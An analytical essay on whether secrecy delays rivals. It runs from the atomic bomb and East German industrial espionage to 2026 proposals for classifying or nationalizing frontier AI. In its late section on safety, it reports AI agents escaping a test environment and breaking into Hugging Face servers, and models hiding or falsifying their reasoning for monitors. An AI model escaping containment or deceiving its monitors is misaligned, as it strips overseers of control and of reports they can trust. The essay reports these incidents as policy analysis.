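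The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most valuable secret, that an atomic bomb would work. The Soviet government immediately expanded its program. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists argued that once the world knew the bomb existed, the Soviets were bound to build one eventually, with or without espionage. That is probably right, but it leaves open how many years secrecy could have delayed the Soviet bomb.

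### What Germany learned and didn't learn

American physicists were more successful at keeping nuclear secrets from Germany, though they started badly. In early 1939 Szilard got several American groups to hold back their measurements of how many neutrons each splitting nucleus released, and asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris to do the same. In early April the French cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had read an American news release that seemed to show the result was already out, but the release described a different and harmless effect.

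The French published their estimate of three to four neutrons on April 22. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission and started a project in the war office. Weart credits the article with prompting government-backed research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

It is less clear how long silence would have kept the result secret. Weart thinks the experiment was hard enough that only the French and Szilard's colleagues at Columbia were then attempting it. But *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* also counts a Soviet measurement that April. Since three groups got the same answer within weeks, a pact between two of them might have delayed the news by some months.

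Szilard had more success the following spring in keeping Fermi and Herbert Anderson's graphite measurement secret. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested it, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, eventually persuaded him not to publish. When German physicists got the wrong answer later that year, no published figure contradicted theirs, and they had little reason to check. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

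This is the best case for secrecy in the atomic story, but it has weaknesses. According to Ord, Soviet physicists correctly assessed graphite and published the result in *The Physical Review* in 1940, and nobody who needed it seems to have noticed. German physicists, however, would probably have paid more attention to Fermi, who had just won a Nobel Prize. Even with graphite, Germany would have needed far more money than it ever gave its program. The British had also measured graphite incorrectly and didn't find out until the Americans told them, so secrecy kept the right answer from an ally too. Secrecy did so much damage to the German program only because of a mistake that the Americans couldn't have predicted.

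Louis Turner of Princeton set out the idea behind the plutonium bomb in a May 1940 paper, which predicted that reactors would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could split. He withheld the paper from publication at Szilard's request. German physicists had the same idea by July, but the Soviets learned of it only through spies, nearly three years later.

The Soviets could have started from a published paper. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists reported the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. British scientists protested at the publication, but Soviet scientists only found the paper in 1943, after espionage had shown them what to look for. As with Ufimtsev's theory of radar reflections, publishing a result didn't mean a rival would use it. *The Physical Review* printed many of the withheld papers, including those on the discovery of plutonium, in April 1946 (APS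 News (2024)).

### East Germany's industrial spies

Atomic espionage is a single case with a few famous spies. East Germany provides a larger sample because its foreign intelligence service kept a database of what its informants sent from the West. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses this database to study how much stolen information helped East German industry between 1970 and 1989.

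The database has 189,725 entries, each with a date and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match entries to industries, then asked whether East Germany caught up faster in industries where it had recently stolen more. They measured this using total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labor and equipment.

Espionage helped East Germany catch up with West Germany faster. A typical increase in stolen information (one standard deviation) narrowed the productivity gap by 7.3 percentage points, according to the technology think tank ITIF (2022). Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, East Germany's productivity as a share of West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. A share of 40%, for example, would have been about 35%.

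Glitz and Meyersson tested whether East Germany had simply spied most on industries that were about to improve anyway. One test used only informants who were already in place at the start of the period, and another looked at what happened when an informant suddenly stopped reporting. Both gave slightly larger effects. As expected, East German spying had no apparent effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries.

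The benefits came mostly from a small number of high-quality items, and were largest in industries that were already close to the West German level. According to an earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), West Germany's advantage in electronics in 1989 was 416% and would have been 562% without espionage. Spying narrowed the gap substantially but still left East Germany far behind. It also seems to have displaced some of East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the whole effort a failure because scientists who worked with stolen secrets couldn't discuss them openly.

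These were mainly company secrets and goods under Western export controls, so the study doesn't measure how well classification works. Its most useful finding is that a stolen secret most helps a rival who was already close to discovering it. That rival is also the most likely to discover it without stealing anything. In the formula for a country's lead, L, the share of the advantage that leaks, therefore depends partly on the rival's skill.

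### The Seitz task force

A Defense Science Board task force (1970) guessed that the Pentagon's tightly controlled information stayed secret for about five years on average, and advised the Pentagon not to count on more than one year for anything vital. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired the task force, and its members included Edward Teller, who had spent decades designing nuclear weapons. They also suspected that classification sometimes kept information from America's friends more effectively than from its enemies.

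The task force thought the Pentagon could cut classified technical information by perhaps 90% and then protect the rest more easily. It wanted basic research and most early development to be open. Secrecy would begin as a project approached the blueprint stage, when a rival could copy detailed drawings and manufacturing methods, and would ease once the weapon was in service and many people knew about it. War plans, intelligence sources and unrepaired weaknesses in weapons would stay secret. At the time, a Top Secret technical document on the normal schedule took twelve years to become public.

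Some members wanted to go further and abandon secrecy altogether, even if the Soviets didn't, but the group agreed that this was politically impossible. The group also worried about recruitment. One member predicted that if the best scientists kept avoiding secret laboratories for another decade, American weapons research would become little better than mediocre.

The task force presented its estimates of one and five years as guesses. Some secrets lasted much longer. The Germans did not find out during the war that the Allies were reading Enigma, and IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about sixteen years. But a secret kept from one country can still reach another. Cairncross, who gave Moscow the MAUD summary, also gave the Soviets important decrypted messages while working for Britain's codebreaking agency.

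The task force cited the hydrogen bomb as a case where secrecy hadn't delayed Britain or China for long. The United States first tested one in 1952, Britain in 1957 and China in 1967. China's fifteen-year lag behind the United States was long by most standards, but its test came only three years after its first atomic bomb, while France took eight years. Here too, the date depended heavily on when a country started and how hard it tried.

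### Did opening a field speed it up?

The task force named three areas that it thought had gained from openness: microwave electronics and computers, after the release of wartime research in 1946; nuclear reactors, after the government declassified the field in the mid-1950s; and the transistor, which Bell Laboratories had developed openly.

All three did well, but other things changed at the same time. For example, a 1954 law let private companies build reactors just as information about them became available. The transistor was never classified, so nobody can compare its progress with and without secrecy.

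Controlled fusion isn't on the task force's list, but it is a cleaner test because several governments made their research public at the same time. In the 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were all trying in secret to generate power by fusing hydrogen nuclei. They presented much of this work at a conference in Geneva in 1958.

Ten years later, Soviet physicists reported that their tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber, was holding gas at much higher temperatures than Western machines could. Many Western physicists didn't believe them. In 1969 a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed the measurements, and within a year Princeton had converted its main fusion machine into a tokamak. If the Soviets had kept their results secret, the Americans might have spent years longer on a worse design.

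That is good evidence that openness helped the field as a whole, though it also ended the Soviets' lead. Governments may have been willing to share because fusion power had proved difficult and offered no quick military advantage. Even with this openness, no fusion plant was supplying electricity to the public decades after the Geneva conference.

### Other reviews and the case for delay

Later panels mostly agreed with Seitz about basic research. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel under former Cornell president Dale Corson examined whether the Soviets were gaining too much from American universities. It judged the risk acceptable and recommended "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead by working faster. President Reagan adopted much of this approach in 1985. His directive NSDD-189 required agencies to leave the results of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted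 as far as possible, and to classify any results they needed to control.

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's commission, which reported in 1997, was more concerned with how secrecy affects a government's judgment. One of Moynihan's main examples was Venona, the American program that decoded Soviet spies' messages. The Soviets knew about it by the late 1940s, yet officials kept the results from the public for decades while Americans argued over who had been a spy. Moynihan wanted a law to define and limit secrecy.

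Steven Aftergood, a specialist on government secrecy, reviewed Moynihan's book on the subject in *The Perils of Keeping Secrets* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999). He agreed with much of the history but thought Moynihan had overlooked agencies' recent progress in declassifying about 400 million pages in two years. He also doubted that Congress would use a new law to reduce secrecy, because it had recently been resisting declassification.

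Some reviews were less critical. *Major Reviews of the U.S. Secrecy System*, an appendix to the Moynihan commission's report, summarizes several. In 1956 a Pentagon committee under Charles Coolidge found the system "sound in concept" but thought officials classified far too much. In 1985 General Richard Stilwell's commission blamed poor implementation more than the policy.

These are all expert judgments, and none of the panels measured how much faster a field moved after declassification or how much sooner a rival caught up. The Seitz group said it had examined only a few cases in detail because it was short of time and staff. Its members had experience of secret work, which gives their criticism some weight, but scientists may notice the frustrations of secrecy more readily than its benefits, which are mostly delays to rivals abroad.

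People can accept that secrets leak and still defend classification. Quist points out that one purpose of classification is to delay an adversary and make it spend its own resources finding the answer. If a country can field a new weapon a year before its enemy learns how to counter it, a year of secrecy is enough. The Seitz group agreed that temporary secrecy was useful, as long as the country followed each advance with another.

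In 1945 a committee under the physicist Richard Tolman advised that how much to release from the Manhattan Project should depend on when the next war was likely. If war might come within five or ten years, there were probably good reasons to control much of the scientific information closely. But the committee thought such control would "disastrously" weaken the United States in the longer run, perhaps twenty years ahead. On that view, officials need to forecast the danger before they can decide how much to classify, and those who always expect a war within ten years will always see a reason to delay release.

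## Proposals to nationalize or classify frontier AI

Since 2024 several writers have predicted that the American government will take charge of frontier AI for the sake of national security. They often compare this to the Manhattan Project, which combined three things that a government can choose separately:

- Public ownership: the government owns the laboratories or the technology.
- A single central project: one organization does all of the most advanced work, whoever owns it.
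- Classification: the government decides by law who may have the information.

Lockheed, a private company, built the classified F-117 while Northrop worked on its own stealth bomber. After 1958, governments funded fusion research and let scientists publish it.

AI companies already keep secrets without a government order. They rarely explain how they train their best models, and most American companies don't release the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who copies that file has the model. A company can decide to publish its trade secrets, but if the government classified them, only officials could make that decision.

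### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. His argument has five steps:

1. If AI keeps improving at its recent rate, it could do the work of AI researchers by about 2027. Progress would then speed up and could produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by the end of the decade.
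2. A country that got superintelligence even a little before its rivals could gain a decisive military advantage.
3. AI companies can't keep out the spies of a determined state such as China, so an American lead could disappear at once.
4. The executives of a private company shouldn't command something so powerful.
5. The government will therefore step in by 2027 or 2028 with a national effort, "The Project".

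Aschenbrenner wants to protect both the weights and what he calls algorithmic secrets, the methods for building better models. According to *AGI as National Security*, an anonymous summary of his essay, he thinks the methods need protection sooner because researchers are working them out now. He wants researchers to get security clearances, work in rooms built for classified material and accept compartmentalization.

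Readers disagree about whether Aschenbrenner's proposal is nationalization. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* calls it the largest nationalization in American peacetime history and contrasts it with Aschenbrenner's professed faith in the private sector. But Aschenbrenner compares the companies' future position to that of Boeing or Lockheed, which do secret work for the Pentagon and are still owned by their shareholders. He is firmer about centralization and secrecy than about ownership.

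He accepts that security would slow American research, but argues that the country would be better off losing 10% of its speed than keeping its full speed while China stole everything. By the formula for a country's lead, he is right if nearly everything leaks now. An open program then has almost no lead, so secrecy increases the lead as long as the slowed program is still faster than its rival would be on its own. After a 10% slowdown, the American program would still be much faster than a rival moving at half of full American speed, but slower than one moving at 95%. Compartments as strict as he wants might also slow research by more than 10%.

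One of his historical examples is the graphite measurement that Fermi agreed not to publish in 1940. It is an odd example to support a central government project, because scientists at a private university withheld the result themselves.

### The commission's recommendation and Gladstone's plan

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes the program's aim as "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The premise is that the United States must build AGI before China does.

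The commission suggested multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they need. But the recommendation doesn't include public ownership, a single laboratory or classification, so it resembles the Manhattan Project more in funding than in secrecy.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a plan from the consultancy Gladstone AI, focuses mainly on security. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, former intelligence officers and data-center builders. They begin from much the same premises as Aschenbrenner: superintelligence may be close, and whoever controls it first may gain a permanent advantage. They add that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs, and that "there is no lead for us to lose" until the labs are secure.

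Harris and Harris would protect weights, research methods and the data centers themselves, mainly from China. American data centers depend on Chinese components that could contain surveillance or sabotage devices, and replacing those suppliers would take years. They therefore want the government to start work on secure data centers before anyone is sure that it needs them. They also want the project to disrupt similar work by adversaries.

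Much of their evidence for the spying comes from people they don't name. One researcher described a running joke that their lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. The public cases they cite include a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets and Chinese hackers who obtained a Microsoft key that opened customers' encrypted data. These cases make the danger credible, but they don't establish that China has obtained every lab's best models.

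Two of their other findings complicate the case for secrecy. They consider Chinese labs "genuine contenders, even absent espionage", and secrecy protects a lead less when the rival can advance nearly as fast on its own. They also report that a large fraction of frontier researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals, which they treat as a security risk. A project that refused them clearances would lose many of its researchers, as TRG lost Gordon Gould.

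Harris and Harris also criticize company secrecy. They were told that some labs try to stop researchers from talking to the government, so China may sometimes know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government does. A government could fix that by giving its own experts access, without owning the labs or classifying anything. The plan leaves open whether to nationalize the labs or hire them as contractors. The proposed oversight draws on the chain of command for nuclear weapons, so that no single person could use the technology unchecked.

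### Arguments against a single project

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a national race to superintelligence would invite attack. Rivals would see an American superintelligence as a threat to their survival, whether the Americans controlled it or lost control of it. They would probably know about the project, since it would need huge data centers and many staff. They could then sabotage it with cyberattacks or, in the worst case, bomb the data centers. In the three writers' view, advocates of a Manhattan Project for AI assume that rivals would not interfere.

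"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war it could not survive. The paper would leave development with companies and protect weights mainly from terrorists and other rogue actors, who could use a stolen model but couldn't build one.

The argument depends on whether rivals could find and stop the work in time. A state can see a data center from space, but it may not notice a better training method that needs fewer chips. Secrecy would make sabotage harder, though a rival that suspected a hidden project might strike earlier. Harris and Harris also expect sabotage, and they conclude that the United States should harden its own project and sabotage others, which is close to the contest Hendrycks and his coauthors want to avoid.

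Forethought, a research group, reaches a tentative no in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It weighs three effects of merging the leading companies' work:

- Racing: a merger would end the race among Western companies. But pooling their computing power might also alarm China and speed up the race with it.
- Concentration of power: companies that compete can limit one another's power, and a merger would remove that check. Whoever ran the project might be able to seize control of the country.
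- Security: one project would have fewer people and sites to protect, and probably more government help. It would also be a more valuable target.

Forethought considers the first and third effects uncertain and the second, the concentration of power, clearly bad, so its case against a merger rests on the second. Someone who thought China was about to steal all the companies' technology could agree about these effects and still favor a merger. But the government could help the companies improve their security without merging them.

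Haydn Belfield (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies form a public-private partnership to carry out the largest frontier AI training runs. He also proposes domestic regulation, an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a chip agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He argues that an allied project would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a single state or company. The partners would have to agree on what to keep secret, and each additional government would give spies another target.

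### Safeguards if a government centralized anyway

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralize AGI development, but assumes that it has done so and draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to examine what would make the project less dangerous.

Most of the recommendations are meant to get bad news to someone who could act on it. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased a model's training computation by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Staff could raise objections anonymously through a representative, and whistleblowers would have legal protection. A board of technical experts could stop the project from training a new model. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, so that the people managing the risk wouldn't be evaluating their own work.

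The paper's historical model is CRITIC, a system the American government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, the time such messages took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. Warnings about the Navy's A-12 stealth bomber reached senior officials, but the officials discounted them or did not pass them on. A board that could halt the work would address that problem better than a faster message system.

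Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests how the government could centralize development without buying companies. Under the Defense Production Act, a president can compel firms to accept defense contracts and can control the distribution of scarce supplies. Taking most of the advanced computing power for a government project could stop companies from training frontier models elsewhere. Lawyers dispute whether the president could go that far without Congress or the courts.

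### What the American government had done by December 2026

The United States had no national AGI project by early December 2026, and frontier AI companies remained private. But officials were influencing which models the companies released, partly under rules that the public couldn't read.

Officials can't simply classify a company's model, because the executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns or controls. A government contract can bring a company's work under those rules, and a secrecy order can cover an AI invention that someone tries to patent. Congress could go further with a "born secret" law like the Atomic Energy Act.

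President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2. The order directs officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. The director of the NSA decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this process to create a mandatory license.

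The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a memorandum three days later directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help companies secure their data centers and models. It also warns that collecting sensitive model details on federal computers could give attackers a new target.

The arrangement soon looked less voluntary. That month the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. The Brennan Center (2026) described the episode as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. PYMNTS reported that officials then pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Export controls don't require the government to own anything,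 which may be why officials chose them. By November, Anthropic had publicly released a newer version of Fable.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but didn't publish it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the text says it doesn't restrict open models, those whose weights anyone can download, once developers have released them. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed basic uncertainties, such as which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with other governments.

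The test is also classified, and the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The paper recommends having federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standard. Their staff could work with classified material and wouldn't depend on AI companies for money. But they depend on the Pentagon, so they might be less independent of the NSA than of the companies.

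In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Days later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). The accord is voluntary, but Clayton's appointment gave the intelligence agencies a larger role in AI policy.

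The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is a publicly run AI program, though not a project to build AGI. Trump launched it in November 2025 with an order comparing its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order directs the department to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and government scientific data in a platform where researchers can train AI models for science and use AI to test hypotheses. It requires security rules for the platform, but companies can join as partners and still build their own frontier models.

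*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, describes a different approach that Congress was considering. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Neither this draft nor the two other major proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, had become law. Evaluators inside the companies could give the government the knowledge that Harris and Harris say it lacks, without changing ownership or competition. Secrecy rules would determine how much the evaluators could tell the public.

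### The cryptography findings

In 2026 the government and two AI companies had to decide how to handle mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and reported them to the government. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks had been going on since the summer and that Google had also reported progress, to a lesser extent. The companies hadn't broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

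In early December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked the labs to pause, but says it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports that it had requested a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The NSA had tried to restrain university cryptographers between 1977 and 1981.

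Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced no pause in their joint statement of December 5, but said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

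They did publish the remedy, which is to move to the newer "post-quantum" standards. These rest on different mathematics, so the weaknesses don't affect them. On December 2 the NSA had urged everyone to make the move, and a bank can do so without knowing how the attack works. Anthropic and OpenAI planned to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

Restricting access makes existing findings harder to steal, while a pause reduces the number of new findings that could be stolen. Neither stops a foreign laboratory from discovering the same weaknesses itself, which is a serious possibility because two companies had already found them separately. A pause could also leave defenders unaware of further weaknesses, and Anthropic and OpenAI argued that finding them early gives defenders time to act. But more research makes sense only if the companies can keep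 the results from attackers until banks, hospitals and governments have changed their systems.

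## How far the historical findings apply to frontier AI

Most of the evidence on secrecy comes from weapons, ciphers and military aircraft, while frontier AI is also a product that people use at work and at home. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons has won out over at least fifty others. She objects that nothing in the nuclear world resembles a company's public release of a general-purpose AI model, where most of the harm would come later, from what some users did with it. She still finds the comparison useful in one respect, because an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people.

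Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses across the whole economy, is hard to detect from outside and is developed largely by private companies. Hatz replies that the comparison can help even if the two technologies differ, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The works disagree about secrecy. Grace (2015) found that Szilard's campaign to withhold results had limited or ambiguous success, while Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argued that secrecy can badly damage an organization's deliberations.

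The historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects in *Against historic normalization* that people turn to history when they are uncertain and usually choose a story that ends well, such as an arms race that governments managed to control. Coral, in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, prefers the Human Genome Project as a model. But that project's leaders weren't trying to keep their results from a hostile state, so it provides little evidence about rivals.

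### Speed inside the program

Compartmentalization delayed the historical projects most when the work needed ideas from several specialties, and much less when it was mostly construction. Frontier AI involves both kinds of work. Electricians can build a data center without knowing how anyone will train a model in it, but researchers looking for a better training method need to talk to each other.

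AI companies already hide their methods from one another, so classification would take away little of their researchers' access to competitors' work. Researchers would lose more if the government also stopped them from talking freely with their own colleagues, as the Army did in Chicago but not at Los Alamos.

Protecting model weights should slow a lab down much less than protecting methods would. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND report on securing AI models, says most work at an AI lab doesn't require direct access to the full weights of its best model (AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025)). The strictest rules could therefore apply to only a few small groups.

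Security clearances are a bigger problem. By one count, nearly half of top AI researchers earned their first degree in China, though that doesn't show how many would fail a background check. A check can take months or even years, which is a long time in this field. Researchers who dislike the rules can also leave, whereas a physicist in 1943 had few other places to work on a chain reaction. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, predicted that top engineers would join a startup before they would move to "rural North Dakota".

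History is a poorer guide when AI systems do much of the research, as they increasingly do. Copies of a model don't need individual background checks, and a project could let them read the work in every compartment. They might then notice connections that the human researchers couldn't, which would recover some of the time lost to secrecy. But the project would give the widest access to a system that its staff don't fully understand. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a board limit the authority of such systems and that oversight increase as they speed up the research.

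### Spread at home

Wartime secrecy orders reduced follow-on invention by outsiders but had no clear effect on inventions by government contractors. University researchers and small AI companies are already outsiders, because they can't read the leading companies' methods. Classifying those methods would therefore deprive them of less information than the patent studies might suggest.

Restricting access to AI models would do more harm than keeping their training methods secret. Customers can use a model without knowing how it was trained, just as people could listen to a transistor radio without knowing Bell's manufacturing methods. But a factory or hospital without access to the best AI could miss a tool with hundreds of uses, whereas an engineer who couldn't read a secret radar patent missed one idea. The harm to civilians would therefore depend mainly on whether the government still let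 companies sell access.

Companies might restrict access without any government order. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that people at both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The companies could still offer outsiders some of the benefits through products for science, mathematics or business. If they were already withholding the models, classification would affect civilian users less, though officials might also block those products.

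### Speed of rivals

Important ideas from the atomic bomb project usually leaked within two months to two years, but the Soviets still spent years building reactors and factories. A thief who copies a model's weights can skip the equivalent of much of that work, because they don't have to train the model again, although they still need chips to run it. The file may be enormous, but copying it is trivial for someone with unrestricted access.

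Theft does more damage if the stolen model can do AI research, because the model can speed up the rival's later progress. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country makes one unit of progress a year, its rival makes half a unit, and the country is one unit ahead. If the rival steals everything, the lead falls to zero and takes two years to rebuild. If the stolen model also raises the rival's own progress to 0.8 units a year, rebuilding takes five years. This is why model weights deserve more protection than most of the historical secrets.

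Training methods are more like the ideas that Soviet spies stole. Ord expects such secrets to be harder to keep in peacetime or in a company than they were at Los Alamos. He concedes that only the Soviets spied so successfully, and that they had help from communist sympathizers, who may have no modern equivalent. But he guesses spying will remain effective, and suggests that a belief in open technology might motivate some leakers.

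A rival can also learn from a model without stealing it. In distillation, developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. Nevo says there is no reliable way to connect a model to the internet and ensure that nobody can extract sensitive information from it. Britain lost its secret radar when a bomber crashed on the second mission, whereas an AI company gives rivals access to its product on the day of release. Even an unreleased model can reveal what is possible. Mills says that an Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. The proof could show foreign laboratories that such a model was feasible, much as Hiroshima showed the Soviets that an atomic bomb was feasible.

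In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The agents found paths into sales, personnel and IT systems, and Anthropic confirmed limited access (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026) lists meeting notes and internal messages among the exposed data. Anthropic said its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that nobody had reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

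The intrusion is therefore weak evidence about how easily spies could steal weights. It raises more concern about training methods, because researchers may discuss them in meetings and messages, though the reports don't say that any research leaked. A startup is a much weaker attacker than a state. A lab at the highest of RAND's five security levels would have to withstand spy agencies with more than 1,000 people working on such operations.

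Aschenbrenner may be right in *Situational Awareness* that companies can't stop such agencies alone, but officials can help secure a company's computers without classifying its research. Companies could also copy some government practices, such as the NSA's rule that two authorized people must approve high-risk tasks. Security clearances don't stop every insider, and the NSA adopted the rule after Edward Snowden, who had a clearance, leaked its secrets in 2013.

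### Safety knowledge behind company walls

The physics needed to prevent chain-reaction accidents at nuclear plants was known, but often not to the people handling the material. AI developers have a harder problem because researchers haven't found technical solutions for controlling the most advanced models, according to Mills, who draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders think solutions can be found, while others want companies to stop training new models.

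This difference makes openness about safety more valuable for AI than it was for the US Navy's reactors, which Admiral Rickover's engineers understood well enough to teach. Nobody has yet found a solution that an AI project could teach its staff, so the project needs more people looking for one. According to the Center for a New American Security (2025), expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, so some of the best critics of a company's safety work are probably at its competitors.

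Unlike a secret bomb design, a secret AI system can also attack outside computers. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development platform. Unreleased models were responsible. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A government that classified such a model could keep the public from knowing about it without preventing this kind of attack.

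Mills's sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Outsiders can't check this, because the models are unreleased and the sources are anonymous. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic replied that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. These replies are also hard to assess from outside. If the work were classified, employees who described it to a reporter could face prosecution as well as dismissal.

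OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard such disputes are to judge. By October 1, OpenAI had said they broke its rules on handling sensitive information (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026)). The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied mishandling information. They wrote in an open letter that communications about the firings had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

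Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said talking to it was his job. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on ways to monitor AI, said he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

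Outsiders can't tell who was right without seeing the shared material or the rules that OpenAI applied. Even if OpenAI was justified, employees could become more cautious because they might not know which conversations with an evaluator were safe. Classification would make the rules more formal, which might help, but would also raise the penalty for a mistake.

Government control wouldn't necessarily make a project more careful. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that officials may accept lower safety standards to put AI to military use. Chernobyl and the A-12 show that a government program can be under as much pressure to deliver as a company.

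Ord argues against the suggestion that developers build more powerful AI first and solve the safety problems shortly before it reaches human-level ability. If a project's ideas leak as quickly as those behind the atomic bomb did, its rivals will be close behind when it needs time for safety work. Secrecy might still give the project a few months for final checks, but the project would have to do the basic safety research alongside the rest of its work.

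### What to protect and what to share

The table shows one reasonable way for a government to sort five kinds of information if it has decided to classify part of a frontier AI project.

| Information | Protect or share | Who would have it | When the restriction would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Protect | The few staff who handle them, plus supervised reviewers | When models that anyone can download are as capable |
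| Training methods | Protect a short list | The project's researchers | After a year, unless officials justify an extension |
| Dangerous-capability results | Share the conclusions, protect the details | The public gets the conclusions, and reviewers and defenders get the details | When defenders have had time to respond |
| Incident reports | Share | Other developers first, then the public | When the developer has fixed the weakness |
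| Safety techniques | Share | Everyone | No restriction |

**Model weights** are the clearest case for protection, because a thief gets a working product and few staff need to handle them. They may also be easier to restrict legally, because Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably covers AI algorithms but not weights. The main drawback of restricting them is that outside safety researchers can't examine a model's internals without its weights. They could study weaker, downloadable models, but those might not have the same problems. Supervised access to the real weights would help, but only for a small number of people.

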